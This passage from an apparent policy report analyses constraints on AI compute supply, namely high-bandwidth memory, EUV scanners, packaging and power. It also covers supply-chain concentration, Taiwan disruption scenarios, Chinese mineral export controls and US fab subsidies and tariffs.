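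Newer accelerators carry much more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. Export controls also affected the supply of HBM, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed off that market. More of the supply then went to American designers, but their demand grew so fast that the shortage still got worse.

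By May 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had effectively sold out of HBM, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of the designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory because HBM takes up more wafer area per bit. It needs about three times as much as DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, according to *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026). The wafer area used for one B300's memory could therefore have produced about 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. If memory makers move 10 percent of their DRAM wafers from DDR5 to HBM, the total bits they produce fall by nearly 7 percent.

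The same paper cites a projection that AI will use about 20 percent of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026, along with industry forecasts that supply will stay tight through 2027 and perhaps into 2028. Buyers can't easily switch to older memory, because manufacturers are also making less DDR4, the previous standard. By the end of 2026, DDR4 capacity may be a quarter to a third of its early 2025 level.

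Equipment spending suggests that memory makers are responding. In its July forecast, SEMI expected sales of DRAM equipment to roughly double between 2025 and 2028, to $56.9 billion. Over the same period, it expected sales of foundry and logic equipment to grow by about 60 percent and test equipment by nearly 80 percent. Because these are spending forecasts, they indicate where chipmakers plan to add capacity but not how many more chips they will make.

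American equipment makers can do more to ease a shortage of HBM than a shortage of scanners, because making HBM requires the etching and plating tools that Lam sells. If Lam delivers those tools faster and memory makers have room for them, the supply of accelerators should grow. Extra etching tools will help much less if memory makers are waiting for EUV scanners.

### What limits compute in late 2026

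The table ranks constraints by how much relieving each one alone would soon increase the number of accelerators in use. New tools rank last in 2026 because they can't produce chips quickly enough to help. The ranking is a judgement, and the constraints in the middle are closer in importance than they appear from their ranks.

| Rank in late 2026 | Constraint | Evidence | Likely importance in three to five years |
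|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-bandwidth memory | All three makers effectively sold out | Lower, as new DRAM capacity opens |
| 2 | Leading-edge wafers | TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 | High, and dependent on EUV machines and new fabs |
| 3 | Advanced packaging | Supply gap of about 10 percent by year-end | Lower, because TSMC has expanded it quickly |
| 4 | Electricity and data centres | Delays at some sites | High |
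| 5 | Clean-room space | Lam's warning about shortages | Moderate, since a fab can open in under two years |
| 6 | Equipment output | ASML and TSMC both describe tight supply | High, especially for EUV |

Memory is a tighter constraint than wafers because AI chip designers were using nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2025, but only about a tenth of advanced logic capacity. They could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, but there was no large group of other HBM buyers to outbid. The gap is narrowing because Rubin and other new accelerators use 3-nanometre wafers, which are in short supply.

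TSMC told investors in October that it had checked its customers' finances, data centre construction and access to electricity, and that demand still exceeded supply, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. It had sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and data centre sites. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident about demand, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built fabs that nobody needed. Its checks are fairly good evidence that chips are scarcer than electricity overall, even if some sites have chips and no power.

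TSMC also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. But its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the same call that it was impossible to tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

Packaging capacity is still short. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (TechSoda, 2026) cites TrendForce estimates that TSMC's supply gap will shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year, when capacity reaches 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's sources put year-end capacity at only 90,000 to 110,000. If the lower estimate is right, packaging could be a closer third than the table suggests.

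Clean-room space and equipment determine how quickly chipmakers can end the other shortages. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, which is slow compared with recent growth in AI. TSMC now has about 25 building projects under way. Chipmakers' enthusiasm for upgrades is another sign that clean-room space is scarce, because upgrades add output without using more floor space.

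### What could limit compute in three to five years

Equipment matters more over a longer period, because chipmakers have time to build fabs and can't keep taking capacity from phones. Suppose AI companies add 20 gigawatts in 2026, as Patel estimated for the United States alone, and double the amount they add each year. Suppose chipmakers also start 2027 with about 350 EUV machines, and ASML delivers 85 more in 2027 and 110 a year in 2028 and 2029. The next table compares the number of machines available at the start of each year with the number AI would need.

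| Year | New AI capacity | EUV machines available | Needed at 80 wafers an hour | Needed at 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 GW | 350 | 140 | 50 |
| 2028 | 80 GW | 435 | 280 | 99 |
| 2029 | 160 GW | 545 | 560 | 199 |
| 2030 | 320 GW | 655 | 1,120 | 397 |

If AI can use half of the machines, EUV becomes the limit in 2028 if each machine processes 80 wafers an hour, and in 2030 if each processes 230. This roughly agrees with Patel's view that ASML will be the biggest constraint on AI compute by 2030. The date depends heavily on how fast additions grow. If they grew by 50 percent a year instead of doubling, AI would need only about 236 machines in 2029 even at the lower speed, and EUV would not become the limit until 2030.

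Faster machines would push the date back. ASML plans to introduce a machine in 2027 that can process 260 wafers an hour, though in small numbers at first. A more powerful light source could raise the rate from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030, according to KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030*. If real output rose by the same proportion, each gigawatt would need a third fewer machines. ASML may also build more than 110 machines a year, since Fouquet wants to exceed the current plan for 2028.

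Demand could grow just as fast. Kandek estimates that EUV could support at most around 200 gigawatts of AI compute a year by 2030, and reports that OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week and Anthropic wants a similar amount. Together they would need about 104 gigawatts a year, slightly more than EUV could support if phones and other products took half of its capacity.

A shortage of electricity might stop this growth first. Marciniak cites an estimate that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. In the doubling example, AI companies would add more than three times that in 2029 alone. Patel doesn't expect electricity to hold back growth in the United States, but Marciniak's examples show that local grids can be slow to expand. In West London, where data centres had helped use up grid capacity, some housing developers faced a possible wait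 until 2037 for a connection. A study for Virginia's legislature found that the state would have difficulty meeting even half of its expected growth in electricity demand.

A shortage of EUV machines is harder to work around than a shortage of power, because chipmakers have only one supplier, while data centre builders can choose another site or install their own turbines. AI companies may still reach another limit before they reach EUV supply.

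### Better chips and software

AI developers can also get more out of the chips they have by running more efficient programs, which they can do without waiting for a fab. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that designing the model, its software and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings, so it is better understood as the result of many improvements than of one redesign.

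Chip designers have made big gains too. Patel estimates that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100 percent. But part of the gain comes from using more silicon and memory. Blackwell has two large processor dies where the H100 has one, so tripling performance per accelerator would mean only about 1.5 times the performance per die. The B300 has 3.6 times as much HBM as the H100. When HBM is the bottleneck, using more in each accelerator reduces the number that designers can build. Some of the improvement also depends on newer nodes, which require newer tools.

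Rents for old accelerators haven't fallen, as they should have if efficiency gains were making chips less scarce. Patel calculates that an H100 worth $2 an hour in 2024 should have been worth about $1 in 2026 if customers could buy as many newer chips as they wanted. But some AI companies signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40, because better models had made each hour on an H100 more valuable and there weren't enough new chips to push the price down.

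Efficiency gains raise the amount of AI work each accelerator can do, but they don't make extra accelerators less useful. Suppose better software triples the work per chip in a year while the number of chips doubles. Total output grows sixfold. If a shortage of tools keeps the number of chips from growing, output only triples. The shortage halves output no matter how much the software improves. Extra equipment would matter less if customers ran out of profitable uses for cheaper AI, but the rise in H100 rents suggests that this had not happened by early 2026.

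## What concentration means for supply and national security

The shortages of 2026 slow the growth of AI compute, but losing a supplier completely could stop it. The damage would depend on how many other suppliers could replace it and how soon.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries account for a market's sales. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. If one firm sold all the plastic boxes that fabs use to carry wafers, that market would be completely concentrated. But if a dozen other firms could copy the boxes within a month, the seller couldn't hold up chip production for long. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is less concentrated, with three suppliers, but all three are effectively sold out, so if one stopped supplying it, its customers could not buy HBM elsewhere.

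### The concentration index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, according to Akimitsu.

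VerWey lists the market shares of eleven equipment makers, using data from the first quarter of 2018. Squaring those shares and adding them gives about 909 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The table leaves about 31 percent of sales unassigned. If ten firms split those sales equally, they would add about 97, so the index for the whole market was probably around 1,000. Castellano's shares for 2025 give about 1,160 for the five largest firms alone, but they cover only wafer fab equipment.

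EUV lithography has one seller, so its concentration index is 10,000. This doesn't show up in the index for all equipment, which treats the tools as one market, as if a fab that couldn't get a scanner could use an etching tool instead. If there were ten kinds of tool with equal sales, each made by a different monopolist, every firm would have 10 percent of total sales and the index would be 10 × 10², or 1,000, about the same as for the real industry in 2018. But a fab needs all ten tools, so any one of the ten firms could halt its production.

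The index is also higher when it measures countries instead of firms. Countries matter here because export controls can apply to all of a country's equipment makers at once. Grouped by headquarters, the listed firms' 2018 shares were 36.8 percent for the United States, 19.0 percent for Japan and 13.0 percent for the Netherlands. That gives an index of about 1,880, twice the figure for firms. If the three governments coordinated their controls, they would act like a single seller with nearly 69 percent of the market, and the index would exceed 4,700.

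### Concentration at each layer

Akimitsu calculates the index for many AI inputs, using data collected up to July 2026. The table adds a newer figure for Taiwan and some simple calculations. Index values marked "at least" count only the largest share.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fab equipment | About 70% for the top five firms | At least 1,160 | 2025 |
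| EUV scanners | 100% for ASML | 10,000 | Still true in 2026 |
| Leading-edge logic, newer figure | 62% for Taiwan | At least 3,800 | 2024 |
| Leading-edge logic, older figure | 92% for Taiwan | At least 8,500 | 2021 or earlier |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% for the top firm | 4,174 | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging for accelerators | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 2025 |
| AI accelerators | 86% for the top firm | At least 7,400 | 2025 |

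Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the chain.

The 92 percent figure for Taiwan is out of date. Akimitsu presents it as a 2025 figure but credits it to Khan and colleagues' 2021 report, and Taipei Times (2021) used it that June. Sources also differ on what it measures. ITIF (2025) gives it as Taiwan's share of manufacturing capacity for the most complex logic chips, while Fortune (2023) gives it as TSMC's share of the most advanced chips produced. The 62 percent figure comes from a Bloomberg Economics study in Insurance Journal (2026), which uses 2024 capacity data. New fabs elsewhere and a broader definition of advanced chips may together explain the difference.

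Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably well above 62 percent. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners on the island. AMD's competing system uses several Taiwanese packaging and server companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

The index and the top firm's share imply that the other two HBM suppliers have about 22 and 21 percent of the market. If SK Hynix is the top firm, it and Samsung together give South Korea nearly 80 percent, and the index is about 6,600 when calculated by country instead of by firm.

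Nvidia's accelerators would be easier to replace than their high concentration index suggests. If Nvidia stopped selling them, TSMC could use the same wafer capacity and packaging lines to make chips for AMD or Google. Customers would have to adapt their software, which could take months. If TSMC stopped production, Nvidia and most of its rivals would lose their manufacturer at the same time.

### What would happen if supply stopped

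Three thought experiments show how the effects differ. In each, the disruption starts at the end of 2026.

| Event | Compute already running | New compute | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML ships no more EUV machines | Unaffected | Little change for a year or more, then a limit on growth | Soon if ASML can restart, perhaps a decade if another firm must replace it |
| Nobody services installed EUV machines | Unaffected | Falls as machines fail, probably within months | Weeks or months if engineers return quickly |
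| Taiwan's fabs stop | Shrinks slowly as chips age | Falls sharply within months | Months if the fabs survive, years if they don't |

#### No new EUV machines

Suppose chipmakers have 350 EUV machines when shipments stop and use half of them for AI. By Patel's figures, making a gigawatt's worth of accelerators takes about 3.5 machines a full year, so AI companies could still add 50 gigawatts a year. If they doubled their additions each year from 20 gigawatts in 2026, they would reach that limit in 2028. If the machines ran at ASML's official speed, the limit would be over 140 gigawatts a year, and AI companies wouldn't reach it until 2029.

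The loss would grow over time. Chipmakers would have about 655 machines by the start of 2030 with ASML's planned deliveries, and 47 percent fewer without them. They could make up some of the loss by patterning more layers with DUV or diverting capacity from phone chips.

If ASML's factories were intact, deliveries could restart quickly, though catching up would take years. If a fire or war destroyed them, no other firm could take its place. A new supplier might well need a decade, given how long ASML took to turn EUV into a product.

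#### No servicing

The loss of servicing would be worse at first, because it would affect machines that are already making chips. Fabs run around the clock all year, according to the laser maker TRUMPF, so they have little spare time to make up for lost output. A fab's own engineers can do some repairs, and they could strip one machine for parts to keep others running. But a small fault can ruin wafers long before a machine stops completely.

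There seems to be no public estimate of how long EUV machines could run without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that some advanced DUV machines could become unusable within about a year without it. That prediction remains untested, because ASML was evidently still servicing at least some machines in China in October 2026, when IO+ reported on the MATCH Act's proposed ban.

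If a share of the remaining machines fails at a steady rate, and half of them fail every *h* months, the share still working after *t* months is

$$W = 2^{-t/h}$$

With *h* at 12 months, chipmakers would have 175 of their 350 machines left after a year. With *h* at 24 months, they would have about 247. Either loss is larger than the 85 new machines they would not receive in 2027 if ASML stopped shipments. Recovery could be quick if engineers returned within a few weeks. If they returned after a year, they would have to rebuild and requalify machines that fabs had stripped for parts.

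#### No chips from Taiwan

Accelerators in American data centres would keep running if Taiwan's fabs stopped, and most of them are fairly new. Suppose AI companies have doubled their purchases every year and retire chips after four years. For every 15 accelerators in use, eight are less than a year old and one is due for retirement. With no new supply, the companies would have 14 a year later, a loss of 7 percent. But they would otherwise have bought 16 more and had 30. Most of the damage in the first year would therefore come from lost growth. Companies could also keep old chips longer than planned.

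New production would fall much faster. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would cut the supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent and of less advanced chips by 31 percent. It expects chip inventories to run out within weeks. Samsung and Intel could make some accelerators, but designers would have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process, and both companies have other customers.

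Taiwan imports most of its energy, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger has warned that an energy cutoff could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning and said the supply chain is resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

If Taiwan's fabs were intact but idle, restarting exports could take months. If they were destroyed, chipmakers would need new buildings, thousands of tools and experienced engineers. Replacing 150 lost EUV machines, for example, would take about 19 months even if ASML sent its entire planned output for 2027 and 2028 to the new fabs, and getting a fab working would take longer.

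### Estimates of the economic damage

Published estimates of the economic cost of a Taiwan crisis range from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $10 trillion, mainly because they measure different things. The newest estimate cited here is Bloomberg's from June 2026, which the Taiwanese site TechNews summarized in *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026).

| Scenario | Estimated effect | Reported by |
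|---|---|---|
| One-year halt to Taiwan's chip production | Up to $500 billion in losses for the electronics industry | Taipei Times, 2021 |
| Blockade | $2 trillion for the world economy | Fortune, 2023 |
| Major disruption to chip trade with Taiwan | 59% rise in American logic chip prices | ITIF, 2025 |
| One-year blockade | 5.3% of world output | Insurance Journal, 2026 |
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% of world output, or $10.6 trillion | Insurance Journal, 2026 |
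| War between the United States and China | Over 8% of world output | TechNews, 2026 |

Bloomberg's war figures imply world output of about $110 trillion, so the blockade it models would cost nearly $5.9 trillion, almost three times the older estimate. Bloomberg assumes that phone and car makers lose output in proportion to the missing chips, even if the chips are a tiny part of the product's cost. Stockpiles could reduce the loss, while dependence on particular Taiwanese chips could increase it. If all production that needs chips stopped, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output.

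The war estimate also includes lost trade, blocked shipping and a fall in financial markets. Spreading chip production would prevent only part of that damage. Bloomberg attributes the losses in its blockade estimate mainly to chips, so that estimate is the better guide to the cost of depending on Taiwan for chips.

Bloomberg's estimates could be too high because they assume both crises last a year, though Bloomberg thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner. But the American figure leaves out shortages of critical minerals and may understate the fall in AI investment. Bloomberg thinks the most likely path is rising tension without a major crisis.

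### What dependence means for security

Economic exposure is the clearest security argument. Bloomberg estimates that American economic output would fall 3.2 percent in a blockade of Taiwan and 6.6 percent in a war. The United States made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 but 10 percent in 2022, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025).

The military depends on Taiwan too. Fortune reports that F-35 fighter jets use TSMC components. But an air force needs far fewer chips than a phone company, so it could store several years' supply of some parts. Stockpiling is much less useful to AI developers, because they need very large numbers of new chips, and a two-year-old accelerator may be a poor substitute.

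The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted control of the island long before the AI boom. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. If China learns to manage without TSMC, it will have less to lose from a crisis than the United States will.

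Some people think chokepoints make war less likely. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that ASML's machines could do more than aircraft carriers to deter a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg's figures give this some support, since China would lose 8.9 percent of its output in a blockade and 11 percent in a war, more than the United States in both cases. But economic losses may not deter a government that regards unification as essential. Export controls could also weaken the deterrent, because a country that already can't buy the best chips would lose less if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

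If China captured Taiwan's fabs intact, it could gain enormous leverage over the world economy, as Vision of Humanity argues, but it might not keep that leverage for long. ASML and the American equipment makers would probably stop servicing the machines, and the fabs would then decline as in the second thought experiment.

### The power to deny chips to rivals

Concentration also gives governments power over other countries. Akimitsu borrows two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A government with authority over a central point in a network can cut off its rivals and can learn what they are doing from what passes through that point.

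The ban on EUV exports to China is the best example of a government cutting off a rival. In December 2024, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said it would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce. He had a reason to stress how well the ban worked, since ASML opposed further bans. But his estimate fits the timeline that people close to China's EUV project consider realistic, in which its first working chips would arrive about 11 years after the first products with EUV chips.

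This power belongs to the allies together more than to the United States alone, as the Dutch role in the EUV ban showed.

### Fewer places to monitor

Some researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development if it becomes too dangerous. A concentrated supply chain would make this easier, because inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes one such plan. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips to make sure they went only there. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that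 inspectors would need to monitor fewer than 20 fabs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes, suggests starting with HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines. It treats exporting manufacturing capacity as more dangerous than exporting chips, because an accelerator is useful for only a few years while a fab can keep making new ones. A country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

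Monitoring fabs would still leave large gaps. Inspectors could miss chips that companies had smuggled or hidden before the treaty began. Better software also reduces the compute needed to train a given model, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest rate, a job that needs 9,000 accelerators now would need only 1,000 in two years, so a limit that works today could soon be far too high.

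The supply chain may also become less concentrated before the monitoring technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, or five and a half to eight years in total. If China has its own advanced supply chain by then, inspectors will need cooperation from China as well as from the current suppliers.

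### China's leverage in critical minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and that market's concentration index is 9,804. China also processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and 93 percent of its graphite.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. The suspension also covers antimony, superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite exports. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension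 of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China has also extended its pause on rare earth restrictions by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). These short extensions let China renew the threat whenever trade talks go badly.

A cutoff would matter much more than a price rise. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost. A tenfold increase in its price would make the chip only 0.9 percent more expensive, but a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip.

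AI processors are made mainly of silicon, while gallium goes largely into radio, lighting and power chips. A gallium shortage would therefore probably do more immediate harm to radar and power equipment than to AI accelerator production.

China's control of gallium supply may also be easier to weaken than its control of other minerals. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add recovery equipment to existing plants without opening a mine. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is produced now.

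Price is the main obstacle to new gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. A government could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. Rare earths and tungsten would be harder to replace. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong as the best ones, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

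### Whether to keep the chain concentrated

The case for keeping the supply chain concentrated is that it preserves the power to deny chips to rivals and to monitor their production. Concentration is also cheaper, because suppliers can spread research and factory costs over more sales. If the chain spread to countries that didn't cooperate on export controls, those countries could sell chips or tools to buyers that the United States wanted to exclude.

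The case for spreading the supply chain across more places is mostly that it insures against disruption. If a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world $5.9 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $59 billion a year. Spare capacity that prevented half the damage would be worth up to about $29 billion a year. The 1 percent is an assumption, but even a small risk could justify a lot of spending. Chip companies won't spend that much on their own, because most of the benefit would go to others.

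Another objection to relying on chokepoints is that using them encourages other countries to replace them. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that even a Chinese DUV scanner with poor yields would protect Chinese foundries from future Western decisions. Fouquet made a similar argument about servicing, saying ASML wanted to continue that work in China partly so that Chinese companies wouldn't learn to maintain the machines themselves. The risk is real, though ASML also earns money from the work.

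China faces the same problem with gallium. Since China first restricted gallium exports in 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Recovering gallium is far easier than building an EUV scanner, so China's leverage could disappear much sooner than ASML's monopoly. A country can face this problem even if it never uses its chokepoint, as China's early push for its own chip equipment showed.

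The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because they depend on different kinds of concentration. Inspectors need there to be few companies and fabs, but the fabs don't all have to be in Taiwan. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel ran 20 advanced fabs spread across several friendly countries, a blockade would stop fewer of them, and inspectors would still have only 20 to visit. Spreading out production would help less with EUV machines. A second ASML factory in another country would protect chipmakers against a fire at the first, but ASML would still be their only supplier.

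## Whether building fabs in the United States secures supply

The United States has chosen to spread chip production geographically mainly by paying and pressing companies to build fabs at home. Supply is secure against the loss of a foreign source if AI developers could still get new accelerators without that source. A domestic fab alone doesn't ensure this. A fab in Phoenix that sends its wafers to Taiwan for packaging could keep running during a blockade of the island and still produce no usable accelerators.

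An accelerator needs all its inputs in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one sets the output. If *rᵢ* is the share of the normal supply of input *i* that survives a disruption, the share of accelerators that companies can still make is

$$S = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

Suppose a blockade leaves 30 percent of the usual wafers, 80 percent of the memory and 5 percent of the packaging. Companies could then make only 5 percent of the usual number of accelerators, because packaging would limit output. Another American wafer fab would not increase that output, but doubling American packaging capacity would double it.

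### What the government has done

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories. The largest awards went to Intel (up to $7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron (about $6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). TSMC's award was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona. The plan has since grown to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), so the grant is now 2.5 percent of it. Grants may have helped start the project, but they can't explain most of its growth.

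The investment tax credit is worth more than the grants. The CHIPS Act set it at 25 percent of the cost of a chip or chip-equipment factory, and in 2025 Congress raised it to 35 percent for factories that enter service from 2026. A $20 billion fab could earn up to $7 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. Under the 2025 law, companies have to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, perhaps to meet that deadline.

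In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money was CHIPS Act funding that Intel had already won but not yet received, so the deal gave the company less than $8.9 billion in new cash. The deal made the government a part-owner of one of TSMC's rivals. Asked about that rivalry in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's C. C. Wei said that government money was welcome but that foundries win orders through technology, manufacturing and customers' trust. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the history of GCA, which had federal support and a good stepper but too few buyers, supports his point.

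Tariffs are the newest tool. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump found that imports of chips and chipmaking equipment posed such a threat, and put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced computing chips (황 2026, *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"*). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and the public sector are exempt. A review that could end the data centre exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

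Because of the exemptions, this tariff gives AI developers in the United States little reason to switch to American-made chips. The threat of a wider tariff probably matters more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duties and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). He gave no rate or starting date. In November, when the administration prepared separate tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction, it left out chips because Section 232 already covers them (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

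The Commerce Department attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion pledge to a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, in which Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment. TSMC attributes it to demand from American customers. LaPedus's *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona* quotes an analyst who thought it could be a response to competition from Samsung and from Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, with Intel as a technology partner. All three motives are plausible, and nobody outside TSMC can say how much it would have built without the tariff threat.

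### How a tariff on equipment would raise the cost of a fab

The Section 232 finding covers equipment, but the January tariff doesn't. If a later one did, it would make American fabs more expensive than the foreign ones they compete with. Let *t* be the tariff rate, *q* the share of a fab's cost that goes on tools, and *m* the share of those tools that the fab imports. If suppliers pass on the whole tariff, the fab's cost rises by

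$$\Delta = t \times q \times m$$

Suppose a $20 billion US fab spends 70 percent of its budget on tools and imports 80 percent of them. A 25 percent tariff, which a fab in Taiwan would not pay on the same tools, would add $2.8 billion, or 14 percent, to the fab's cost. If the tax credit applied to the higher price, the government would refund 35 percent of the increase, leaving the fab to pay about $1.8 billion. That would cancel about a quarter of the $7 billion credit on the original budget.

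Such a tariff would do little to shift purchases to American factories in the short run, because no American company makes scanners. A $350 million EUV machine would cost $87.5 million more. Lam would also pay the tariff on etching tools it builds in Malaysia and sells to a fab in Arizona. An exemption for companies building American fabs would avoid most of this damage, and the administration has said it will consider favourable rates for companies that invest in American chip production.

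### The main projects in late 2026

TSMC's Arizona site is the most important one for AI. The table takes the status of most of the site's buildings from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), tool installation dates from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and a reported opening date for packaging from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

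| Project | Product | State | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre logic | High volume since late 2024 | Already running |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | Installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre logic and A16, a more advanced process | Under construction, tools due from September 2027 | End of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | 2-nanometre logic or better | Site preparation in July 2026 | Reportedly 2030 |
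| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Advanced logic | Ground broken in December 2026 | No public date |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly 2028 |
| Intel Arizona | Logic on 18A, Intel's 2-nanometre-class process | In production since 2025 | Already running |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre logic | Still being set up in September 2026 | Originally 2024, later 2026 |
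| Micron Idaho | DRAM | Under construction | First wafers in 2027 |
| SK Hynix Indiana | HBM packaging | Ground broken in August 2026 | Originally 2028 |

In December 2022, TSMC expected its second Arizona fab to start production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The date later slipped to 2028, and in January 2026 TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 at the urging of American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If the fab opens on time, construction will have taken more than four and a half years. At the same pace, the fifth fab would open in the second half of 2031. TSMC is trying to build faster, but Wei told investors in July that there was no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion because it depends on the market.

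The size of the investment is uncertain because TSMC could delay most of the planned $265 billion if AI demand fell. Between December 2020 and September 2026, Taiwan's government approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States, about 17 percent of the plan (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020*, 2026). Approvals come in stages, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the rest is in doubt.

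#### How much leading-edge capacity this would provide

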